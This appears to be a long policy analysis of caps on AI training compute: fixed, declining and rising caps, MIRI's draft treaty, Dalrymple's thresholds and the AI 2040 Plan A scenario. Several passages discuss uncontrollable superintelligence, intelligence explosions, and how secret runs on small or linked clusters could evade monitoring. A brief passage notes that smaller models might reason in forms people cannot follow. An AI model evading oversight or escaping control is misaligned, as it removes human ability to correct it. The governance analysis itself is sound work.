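Both proposals allow for revision because models trained under a fixed cap keep getting stronger, and more developers become able to train them. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^27 FLOP five years from now will match a run of about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP today. A cap that keeps every developer below a dangerous level at first could therefore let many cross it later.

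Recent evidence suggests that this is already happening to Aguirre's number. When he chose 10^27 FLOP in early 2025, no AI system had been trained with that much compute. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, a figure that Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes to the company's chief science officer. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov says that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, but that the disclosure covers some models that advanced the frontier. Anthropic could train a successor to those with ten times the compute and still comply with Aguirre's cap.

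If a government noticed the danger only after a dangerous model had been trained, lowering the cap would not contain that model. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few are needed to run it. To contain the model, the authorities would have to find and monitor far smaller clusters.

The number of developers matters as well as the strength of their models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect decisions about safeguards to vary more as the number of developers grows. Some developers will release models without safeguards, and others will lose control of their model files, as Meta did when its Llama model leaked a week after the company offered it to researchers. If, for illustration, each developer had an independent 2 per cent chance each year of releasing or leaking a dangerous model,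 the annual chance that at least one did so would be about 10 per cent with five developers and about 45 per cent with thirty.

Bernardi and colleagues also argue that if a government restricts all AI above an absolute level of capability, it must supervise more and more small developers as costs fall, and one day perhaps individual citizens. They consider this both impractical and undesirable. They note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later a company called Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Rules that apply to the leading developers of the day, whatever their absolute level of capability, may remain more feasible.

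A fixed FLOP cap avoids much of this problem because the capability it permits keeps rising. Suppose a run at the cap costs $1 billion at first, each dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations every year, and algorithmic efficiency triples annually. After five years, a run at the fixed cap still costs about $190 million, so the authorities need to watch only governments and fairly rich organisations. If they had lowered the cap threefold each year to hold capability constant, a run at the cap would cost less than $800,000, and thousands of universities and small companies could afford to break the law.

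The same small organisations matter under the fixed cap because anyone with $800,000 could then legally train a model as capable as the best one permitted five years earlier. As training gets cheaper, the government must either police these developers or trust them, and a fixed cap commits it to trusting them. That is acceptable only if the models they can train are safe for many people to have.

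### Margins, defences and power

A supporter of a fixed cap can answer that the government should start well below the dangerous level. MIRI's treaty sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP partly to provide such a buffer against algorithmic progress. How long a buffer lasts is simple to calculate. If effective compute at the cap must grow M-fold before a permitted model becomes dangerous, and efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the margin lasts

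ln(M) ÷ ln(a)

years. The table applies this to the lowest and highest rates that Barnett reports, threefold and 60-fold a year, and to one in between.

| Safety margin at the start (M) | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

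Each tenfold cut in the starting cap adds the same number of years of protection, so even a very low cap protects only temporarily while algorithms keep improving. The protection lasts much longer if the law also slows research, as MIRI's treaty is meant to do. If algorithmic efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, a cap set a hundred times below the dangerous level of compute would give more than 11 years of protection. But nobody knows how large that margin is under any proposed cap. Aguirre's limit started above the compute used to train any model then in existence, so its margin is wide only if dangerous models would need far more compute than those models did.

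A low cap also leaves entrants further behind the owners of pre-cap models. A lower starting level therefore helps with safety but makes it harder for entrants to catch up, which is the other aim of a fixed cap. Miotti's ban on possession would remove this conflict, but people would lose models they already rely on.

Others would prepare defences in the time a cap adds before the first capable attacker appears. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, and divide it into discouraging a harmful use of AI, stopping the attempt from succeeding, and limiting the damage afterwards. Against AI-assisted attacks on power or water systems, for example, governments could improve the detection of intrusions, operators could share information about threats, and both could plan rapid repairs.

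A fixed cap is less helpful for defences that depend on studying the new capability first, because it shortens the time between the first and last developers reaching that capability. Defences also do little about the outcome Aguirre fears most, a superintelligent system that people cannot control, because people may be unable to repair the damage.

The last reply is that concentration is dangerous too. Aguirre warns that a few giant companies could use superhuman AI to absorb much of the economy, and perhaps take over governments or be taken over by governments. Bernardi and colleagues list a wider distribution of decision-making power as one benefit of developing AI openly. If a fixed cap lets thirty organisations build what only three could build before, customers and governments depend less on any one of them.

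But equal limits on training do not make those organisations equally powerful. Aguirre's speed limit applies to each connected system, so a company with enough chips could run many separate systems at once. It could also serve far more customers than an entrant with an equally good model. A fixed cap therefore spreads the ability to build strong models more than the income and influence that come from using them. Someone who mainly fears domination by a few companies may still find that worthwhile. But if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, adding developers raises the risk, and the cap has to come down as algorithms improve.

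## The case for lowering the cap as algorithms improve

In a 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wanted governments to set a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and then "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Governments and militaries would not be exempt. States would track every AI chip sold and, if necessary, bomb a data centre that defied the ban.

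Few later proposals are as blunt, but many also propose a falling limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that their drafters generally choose lower thresholds than existing laws do. The drafters also expect to revise these thresholds periodically, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model.

### Why a constant number loosens

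As algorithms improve, a fixed cap on training compute permits stronger models each year without the government deciding to allow them. A fine set in dollars has the same defect, because it deters people a little less each year unless legislators raise it with inflation.

The argument for lowering the cap assumes that there is a level of capability nobody should reach until researchers know how to make it safe. People who expect society to adapt to stronger models as they arrive can agree that a fixed cap allows more capability as algorithms improve and still prefer it, since they may welcome that gradual increase. Yudkowsky thinks that if developers of superhuman AI get safety wrong on the first attempt, nobody will survive to adapt.

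Some critics use the same facts to argue against compute thresholds in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Lowering the threshold over time answers her objection to hard-coding, but not her other point, that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain. If officials can't tell how dangerous a given training run is, they can't tell how far to lower the threshold.

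Lowering the cap would also not be enough on its own for as long as Yudkowsky has in mind. He wrote that AI took more than 60 years to reach its 2023 state, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half that long. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for 30 years, a cap that began at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 5 billion FLOP to offset the gains. A single H100 chip performs that many operations in five millionths of a second. Efficiency will surely not triple every year for that long, but well before the end of such a schedule, the law would forbid computations that any laptop can do.

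### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's team tried to avoid this problem by combining a low cap with limits on research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would cover any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. The same three numbers appear in *Article IV* of an earlier version, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

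Anyone planning a monitored run would have to submit the training code, give inspectors access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the training site. A new international technical body could then follow the run, examine copies of the unfinished model and order a pause. It could also permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

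The book's version is more lenient, because developers may go ahead if the agency neither replies nor extends its deadline within 30 days. Under the later draft, a start-up in a third country would need the consent of both leading AI powers for any training run that used 16 H100 chips for much more than a week.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty's technical body would update the limits to keep pace with developments in AI. The treaty has no timetable for lowering them. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

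The team presents this need for consensus as a defence against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it protects only against raising the cap. While algorithms are becoming more efficient, a council member that wants stronger models can allow them by vetoing every cut.

### Slowing the algorithms

That weakness matters less if efficiency hardly rises. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* asked whether a pause would apply only to training, or also to research that lets people build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training. MIRI's treaty would apply to both. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute it needs, as well as work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run across many sites. Officials would ban some of this work and supervise the rest.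 Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The book's *Article VIII* is broader and covers any improvement to frontier methods that makes developing, deploying or using AI more efficient.

The technical body would also keep a whitelist of training techniques, and developers could use only those techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers could use algorithms that existed before the treaty but not later ones. An inspector who found a new algorithm in the code would have grounds to stop the run and evidence of illegal research.

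An effective research ban makes most cuts to the cap unnecessary. The table shows how far a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP must fall to keep permitted models from becoming more capable.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cut needed each year | Cap after ten years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 67 per cent | 1.7 × 10^19 |
| 1.5-fold | 33 per cent | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 1.1-fold | 9 per cent | 3.9 × 10^23 |
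| None | None | 10^24 |

If algorithmic efficiency stopped rising, a fixed cap would hold capability constant, and fixed and declining caps would be the same policy. MIRI's treaty might therefore look like a fixed cap for years at a time, with officials lowering it only to offset research done despite the ban.

Another reason the draft treaty gives for restricting research is that progress can come in jumps. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate of threefold a year, and a schedule of annual cuts would take as long to catch up. It also raises the concern that approaches to AI quite unlike today's might need so little compute that no cap would restrict them.

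They think governments could enforce the ban because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 research staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. These measures might well expose a large secret programme. The paper acknowledges that a handful of people with ordinary computers would be harder to catch.

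The cap may help the ban somewhat. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* projects that by 2028 the median innovation requiring significant compute will take about 10^24 FLOP to develop, and that caps near that level may slow progress. But MIRI's treaty limits each run separately, so researchers can spread that total over many experiments.

Barnett, a co-author of the treaty, warns that the ban's restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research. Barnett and the other co-authors judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to do enough research to matter. Companies have since given their models a growing share of their research, so governments would need to reassess this before letting owners run their old models unsupervised.

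### Where monitoring runs out

No government has held back a whole field of software research, so the lower rates in the table are hopes rather than forecasts. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments face two problems if efficiency keeps rising quickly. Developers could train dangerous models on monitored chips without exceeding the cap, so governments would have to lower it. People could also train such models undetected on small, unmonitored clusters, and a lower cap would not stop them.

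MIRI's treaty sets the threshold for monitoring clusters at the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that the authorities might notice. Better algorithms would reduce the number of days that such a cluster needs to match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on the day the treaty began, as the next table shows.

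| Years since the treaty began | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 | 730 | 730 |
| 1 | 487 | 243 | 73 |
| 2 | 324 | 81 | 7 |
| 3 | 216 | 27 | less than 1 |
| 4 | 144 | 9 | less than 1 |
| 5 | 96 | 3 | less than 1 |

In practice, therefore, a declining cap has a floor: the largest run someone can finish on unmonitored chips before anyone notices. If a secret run can last three months on 16 H100s, the floor is about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls threefold a year reaches that floor in 1.9 years, and one that starts at 10^26 FLOP reaches it in 6.1 years. If the 10^24 cap had to fall 60-fold a year, the fastest rate Barnett cites, it would reach the floor in six months. This fits Barnett's judgement that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

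Governments could lower the floor by monitoring smaller clusters. According to the treaty proposal, if efficiency triples each year, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring must shrink threefold a year too, from 16 H100s to a single chip in two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so monitoring would have to cover home computers a year or two later. The proposal says that this is probably impossible and would be wrong to try.

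Small clusters are also hard to find. MIRI expects governments to locate sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. It is unsure about sites with 1,000 and thinks that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Its own limit of 16 chips is well below that, and it concedes that governments probably can't monitor this limit reliably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a large amount of compute from the start.

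People might also link several small clusters. Twenty groups of 16 H100s, working together with no loss of speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks. The treaty counts chips networked for one job as a single cluster, so this would be illegal, but someone would still have to detect it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but admits that a competent group might evade the providers.

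### Who the cap would lock out

Critics of declining caps fear that they would freeze the set of developers who hold frontier models, and MIRI's treaty would do this. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, regardless of the compute used, and by MIRI's count there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Grok 4, which took about 500 times the permitted compute, would stay in service, but no rival could train a model to match it. The cap would start far below the compute used for such models, and the treaty's other rules aim to block later efficiency gains, so other developers would be unable to catch up for as long as the treaty lasted.

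Newcomers would have little trouble reaching the cap, since a training run at 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars. In that sense Baxter, who proposes a treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol, is right that a verifiable cap on training runs would let developers compete on more equal terms. Every developer would face the same limit on its next model, but some would already own a model much better than that next one.

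Newcomers could also close part of the gap by building on the older models, many of which are free to download. According to the treaty proposal, there is no feasible way to stop people from using them. Training one of these, Llama 3.1-405B, took 38 times as much compute as the treaty would allow. A company that started from Llama would be about 13-fold behind Grok 4 in training compute instead of 500-fold, and it could add its own post-training up to the limit. How far behind newcomers stayed would depend mostly on which models the incumbents had published.

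The whitelist might help newcomers too, because leaders could no longer pull ahead with new secret algorithms. But a newcomer that tried to rediscover an incumbent's unpublished method from before the treaty might be doing banned research, so the incumbent could keep that advantage as well.

Countries without frontier developers would have even less control over their position. The United States and China would hold the vetoes, and the draft treaty gives other members no right to use a model without its owner's consent. Miotti's treaty has an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI worldwide, but it only commits states to work towards measures in good faith. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* suspected that even this commitment might make some countries less likely to join.

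MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have. That treaty made naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, whereas MIRI's would let owners keep their models. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which MIRI modelled several provisions, is a closer match. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire any. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons. If resentment kept even a few capable countries out of an AI treaty, the lock-in would undermine the safety it was meant to provide.

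### Whether the freeze is intended

MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence and would stay below today's frontier as a precaution. It compares this to braking in fog when there is a cliff somewhere ahead. Someone who wants to protect jobs by stopping all further advances in AI would instead see a freeze as the purpose of the law.

Neither aim requires newcomers to stay behind, because a law can stop everyone from passing today's frontier and still let everyone reach it. Newcomers lose out under MIRI's treaty because it caps training a safety margin below the frontier but lets people keep the old models. MIRI allows the old models partly because nobody could recall the published ones, and partly to preserve the benefits people already get from AI. Barnett adds that continued use would make restraint politically easier.

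MIRI also intends its freeze to end. The conditions for lifting it might include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They might also include a single AI project under global monitoring. If only that project could exceed the cap, one developer could reach the frontier instead of several. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a similar project in 2023, an international consortium to develop advanced AI. The commenter on Miotti's treaty objected to exempting such a body from the cap, arguing that nobody knows how to build human-level AI safely and that the danger is the same whoever builds it.

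### The price, and who pays it

The proposal openly lists the treaty's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might leak sensitive information, and an authoritarian government could abuse the new surveillance powers. The list doesn't include the effect on companies that hoped to catch up.

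They reply that power would be even more concentrated without a treaty, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. By comparison, they see a few companies holding a permanent lead in today's technology as a small problem. This reply is convincing to anyone who shares their forecast. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, or that many companies would reach it together, would expect the treaty to shield incumbents from competition and deliver little in return.

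AI researcher Andrew Ng called a government-imposed moratorium "anti-competitive", according to Longterm Wiki. AI companies' behaviour can add to that suspicion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape its wording.

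A company with a popular model would gain from a rule that let it keep the model and stopped rivals from training an equal one. But a cap as low as MIRI's would also stop that company from training its own next model, and investors have paid for data centres because they expect better models. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint partly for this reason. The suspicion that a cap would serve the leading companies fits a cap just above the compute used to train their current models better than one 500 times below it.

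Leaders would probably keep an advantage even without a cap, as Pilz and colleagues found. But a low declining cap prevents newcomers from ever matching the old models. In the earlier example, even the smallest developer matched them when there was no cap.

### Starting at the frontier instead

A government could avoid most of the lock-in by initially setting the cap at the training compute of the best existing models. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes a ban on frontier models, for example any that used more training compute than GPT-4. Smaller models would remain legal or go through a regulator. If the government then lowered the cap in line with gains in algorithmic efficiency, newcomers using up-to-date methods could catch up with the incumbents as training became cheaper.

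The higher cap would make monitoring easier at first. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips. The higher cap would also take about four years longer to reach the floor calculated above. But the government would lose its safety margin. MIRI thinks frontier models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities, and under this plan the number of organisations able to build such models would keep growing.

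The frontier also advances while governments negotiate a cap. A limit at GPT-4's level would have matched the best models of early 2023, but Grok 4 used about 24 times as much training compute. A treaty that took effect now with that limit would lock newcomers out much as MIRI's would. If governments instead promised to set the limit at the frontier on the starting date, companies would have a strong incentive to finish the largest training run they could before then, since they could keep the resulting model. Barnett expects states to stockpile chips before a ban for a similar reason.

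Governments could remove that incentive by choosing the cap's level when talks began and making owners shelve any larger model they trained in the meantime. It would then be difficult for governments to prove to one another that nobody had kept a copy, as it would be under Miotti's ban on possession.

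## The case for raising the cap on a schedule

Governments may lift a cap on training compute, or the treaty behind it may collapse. Developers could then immediately train with all the compute the cap had kept them from using, and AI might improve more in a few months than it had in years. Researchers call this delayed potential progress an overhang. Supporters of a rising cap hope it would release the overhang gradually, and this is their main argument against a fixed or declining cap.

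### How an overhang builds up

Under a fixed FLOP cap, developers apply new algorithms as soon as they find them, so mostly chips accumulate. A company can keep buying chips to serve its customers, because a training cap doesn't restrict inference. It can then switch those chips to training the day the cap ends. A declining cap that offsets efficiency gains lets algorithms accumulate too, since nobody may use them to train a more capable model.

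In the earlier example of five developers, every cap starts at 10^26 FLOP, and after five years Developer 1, the largest, can afford a run of 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how much larger Developer 1's biggest run could become if the law collapsed then.

| Yearly change in the cap | Cap in year 5 (FLOP) | Increase in Developer 1's largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a third | 4.1 × 10^23 | 13,000-fold |
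| None | 10^26 | 54-fold |
| Rises 1.2-fold | 2.5 × 10^26 | 22-fold |
| Rises 1.4-fold | 5.4 × 10^26 | 10-fold |
| Rises 4-fold | 10^29 | None |

A fast-rising cap leaves no overhang, because it has already passed what Developer 1 can afford. But small developers catch up only if the cap rises more slowly than the compute they can afford, and in the example the leader's overhang then keeps growing. A government can spread access and shrink the overhang at the same time only if entrants' budgets grow faster than the leader's.

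### Whether the delay is worth the overhang

An overhang does not by itself show that a limit was a mistake. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, examined the limits on pre-training loss suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (December 2026). They expect companies under such a limit to keep looking for algorithms they are not yet allowed to use. Someone could leak or steal these algorithms, and a company that broke the limit could quickly return to nearly the original trend.

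They also point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. Companies that move chips from research to serving customers can move them back, and companies that delay releasing new models accumulate stronger ones internally.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that an overhang makes a limit harmful on balance only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time before it. Suppose a limit holds for five years and developers then need one year to catch up with the old trend. People get five more years to prepare, but only one year to study the intermediate models they would otherwise have studied over six. That may suit work that mainly takes time, such as passing laws or protecting power grids, but it is worse for safety research that needs experiments on models nearly as strong as the dangerous ones.

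They also note that the overhang may never be released, because the limit may prove durable or governments may lift it only gradually. The possibility of lifting it gradually weakens the case for raising a cap from the start. A government could hold the cap fixed for five years and then raise it fourfold a year, in which case Developer 1 would take about 3.8 years to work through its 54-fold overhang. The overhang argument therefore supports planning how a cap will end, but it supports raising the cap from the first day mainly if governments fear that the law will collapse before they can end it in an orderly way.

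### A limit that rises every day

*Compute Thresholds* (2023), a LessWrong post by the researcher David A. Dalrymple (davidad), sets out a rule of this kind. The rule aims to prevent accidents during training.

The rule has two limits. Specialist inspectors would have to oversee any run above the lower limit, the Frontier threshold. They would use a fixed share of the run's compute to test the unfinished model for dangerous abilities, and could pause training if the model looked too dangerous for the precautions in place, though the developer could appeal. The law would forbid any run above the higher limit, the Horizon threshold, unless a supermajority of an expert board and every government in the agreement approved an exception.

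Both thresholds would rise slightly every calendar day, on an explicit schedule, to avoid the shock that might follow the end of a pause. Both would also drop quickly when the expert board voted to offset a discovery that made compute go further. Dalrymple gives no figures for the rises or the drops, and they determine which way the limits move. If the daily rise is r and the drops in a year add up to a g-fold cut, the limit changes each year by a factor of

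(1 + r)^365 ÷ g

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If the board offset every gain, its cuts would compound to a factor of 3 a year. If it missed half the progress, they might compound to only about 1.7, because two successive 1.7-fold gains multiply to about 3. The table shows the yearly change in the limit, and a figure below 1 means the limit falls.

| Daily rise | No cuts | Cuts of 1.7-fold a year | Cuts of 3-fold a year |
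|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 per cent | 2.07 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 per cent | 4.29 | 2.48 | 1.43 |

A daily rise of 0.2 per cent roughly doubles the limit in a year without discoveries. When discoveries trigger full cuts, the same schedule lowers the limit by about 30 per cent a year, so a cap that is scheduled to rise can fall for as long as research goes well.

With full cuts, the drops in the cap cancel out the gains in efficiency, so the effective compute of the largest permitted run grows at exactly the daily rate, however fast algorithms improve. The government is in effect publishing a schedule for capability. Unlike the declining caps that lock entrants out, this schedule still lets new models overtake old ones. At 0.2 per cent a day with full cuts, the top developers in the example would match the pre-cap model after 3.2 years, compared with 2.1 years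 under a fixed cap.

However, an invention on the scale of the transformer, with its estimated 7.2-fold gain, would cut the limit by the same factor. Rising at 0.2 per cent a day, the limit would take about 2.7 years to recover. A company that had just built a cluster for a run at the old limit could no longer legally do that run. The rule also gives companies a reason to hide discoveries, since they can use a hidden discovery under the higher limit.

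Dalrymple would count the compute of earlier models much as Aguirre would, going back to September 2021. A developer that starts from random weights and uses only data provably older than that date has to count only its own run. A newcomer can therefore avoid tracing the origin of its data, but only if it uses nothing written since then.

The proposal also weights each operation by its number format. An 8-bit operation counts as 1 standard FLOP, a 16-bit operation as 1.2 and a 4-bit operation as 0.7. Without these weights, a developer could get more out of the same legal limit by switching to a more precise format.

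### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, includes raising the cap gradually as part of a much larger plan. It describes year by year how the United States and China might avoid a race to superintelligence. This scenario, called Plan A, is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, about ten years later than the authors assume it would otherwise arrive.

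Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Both countries would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that the other can inspect. They would set a common ceiling on AI capability and raise it at the same time and rate. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, with AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make more capable AI safe.

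Alexander's reasons for not going more slowly are mostly separate from overhang. Arms-control deals tend to break down. New START expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The authors also expect inspectors to miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project using those chips might become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough for such a project. If an agreement can last only ten or twenty years, its members should achieve something in that time.

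Plan A would get most of its progress from larger training runs, because governments can count chips and visit data centres but can't recall an algorithm once it has spread. Companies would have to publish all their AI research, and governments could ban the use of methods they considered too dangerous. Another reason for relying on larger runs, which Tom Davidson accepts in his critique of the plan, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), is that very large models can reason in text that people can read, whereas smaller models might need to reason in a form that people can't follow.

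If algorithms barely improve, a ceiling on capability works much like a rising FLOP cap, because governments have to allow a training run about twice as large to double the effective compute of the best model.

### A limit on chips is not a cap on runs

Plan A also limits the growth of computing as a whole, according to a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a review on LessWrong. Countries agree to limit growth in their total production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold a year, under a system of permits. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and computing hardware equal to 5 billion H100 chips.

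Other accounts give different rates. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode about the plan, describe a limit of one doubling a year. Davidson quotes a supplement in which the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox's figure may therefore refer to the later years.

None of these figures is a training-compute cap. At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s each, 5 billion H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest cap in the treaty proposals, in a little over three minutes. Companies could put all their chips into a single run if a government limited only the number of chips, and could buy as many chips as they liked if it capped only the size of runs. In Plan A, the ceiling on capability and the inspectors restrict training, while the permits restrict how quickly the economy can automate.

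*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* similarly lists agreements to limit each country's stock or supply of chips, modeled on arms-control treaties, as an option separate from Plan A.

### When the cap rises and the chips pile up

Davidson argues that Plan A creates a dangerous overhang of its own, because governments hold software back while the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make such an explosion about five times as fast. One that would have taken a year before the agreement would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and perhaps a day if it collapsed in 2040. Whoever broke the agreement could also start using every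 published method that governments had banned.

The proposed answer is deterrence, with each power placing its data centres where the other could destroy them. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return and, by the late 2030s, most of its industry as well.

Davidson would begin with the opposite policy, a ban on building more AI chips and chip factories, with capability rising slowly through better software. This is much like a fixed cap, since the hardware stays the same while algorithms improve. If it went badly, governments could still add chips later, which would be much easier than destroying chips that companies had already bought. The main drawbacks he sees are that software is probably a less safe way to make models stronger, and that new algorithms are more likely than chips to end up in secret projects.

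This objection applies to any rising cap. A company that knows the limit will be ten times higher in a few years has a reason to build the data centre now. A rising cap keeps the gap small between the largest run the law permits and the largest run companies can afford, but it may increase the total compute that people can misuse if the law fails. A rising cap on runs is safer in this respect if another rule limits the supply of chips.

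*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is a major cause of the danger. It suggests that the outcome may depend more on how well researchers understand alignment when the explosion begins, and that they would understand it better after several years of delay. Neither side has evidence from practice. Davidson is unsure which policy is safer, and favours starting with software mostly because governments could reverse that choice.

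### Who can use each increase first

Bornstein and Bedi argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) that the cost of computing has pushed academics and smaller companies to the margins. Critics expect a rising cap to keep them there. When the cap rises, a company that already has chips, data centres and experienced staff can start a larger training run at once. An entrant first has to raise money, find a site with enough electricity and wait for its chips.

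A published schedule reduces the disadvantage entrants face. An entrant that knows the limit three years ahead can tell investors how large a cluster it will need to match the leaders' largest legal training run. Without a cap, the leaders might always build something larger. But the leaders can plan from the same schedule, and they have less computing capacity to add before they reach the new limit.

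How far a late entrant falls behind the legal maximum depends on how fast the cap rises. Suppose the cap grows k-fold a year, and an entrant can carry out a run of any given size only L years after it becomes legal. The entrant's largest run is then 1 ÷ k^L of the legal maximum.

| Yearly rise in the cap | Six months late | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 91 per cent | 83 per cent | 69 per cent |
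| 1.4-fold | 85 per cent | 71 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 2-fold | 71 per cent | 50 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 4-fold | 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 6 per cent |

Early movers always gain something from a rising cap, but they gain little if it rises slowly. If the cap rises 1.2-fold a year, an entrant two years behind still has more than two-thirds of the permitted compute. This assumes that the delay stays constant, but it will grow if the cap outgrows what the entrant can afford. The leaders also make the first sales from each new generation of models and can spend the money on the next cluster.

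Slow increases therefore help entrants, and shared algorithms would too. If every company had to publish its methods, the lasting handicap of using year-old algorithms would mostly disappear. The AI Futures Project expects its publication rule to let dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. The rule would also weaken the incentive to race for new algorithms, because no company could keep one to itself.

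Publication would help entrants only to a limited extent, because they can copy an architecture from a paper but not a huge collection of training tasks or software that engineers have tuned to particular chips. Plan A would deliberately steer research towards advances that are hard to copy, to keep them from secret projects, but honest newcomers would struggle to copy them too.

Publication also helps people nobody is inspecting. A commenter on the plan argued that researchers might well publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of such knowledge, as the United States has done with military radar. The AI Futures Project replied that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but it was open to stricter rules if there were political will and a way to reduce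 the drawbacks. Secrecy also keeps new entrants behind, but people who fear efficient algorithms more than concentrated power will still want it.

### Auctions and the division of permits

Governments that limit total computing must also decide who gets the permits. If they gave permits free to companies in proportion to the chips each already owned, incumbents would receive a valuable asset and could charge newcomers for a share of it. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments under Plan A would instead auction the permits and use the money to pay citizens a dividend.

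An auction makes incumbents pay for their advantage but does not remove it, because the company with the most customers can usually bid the most. In the scenario, a permit for a single robot costs around $200,000 in 2032, and *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the real price to be higher. A government that wanted more developers at the frontier would need further measures, such as reserving some permits for newcomers or limiting how many one company could buy.

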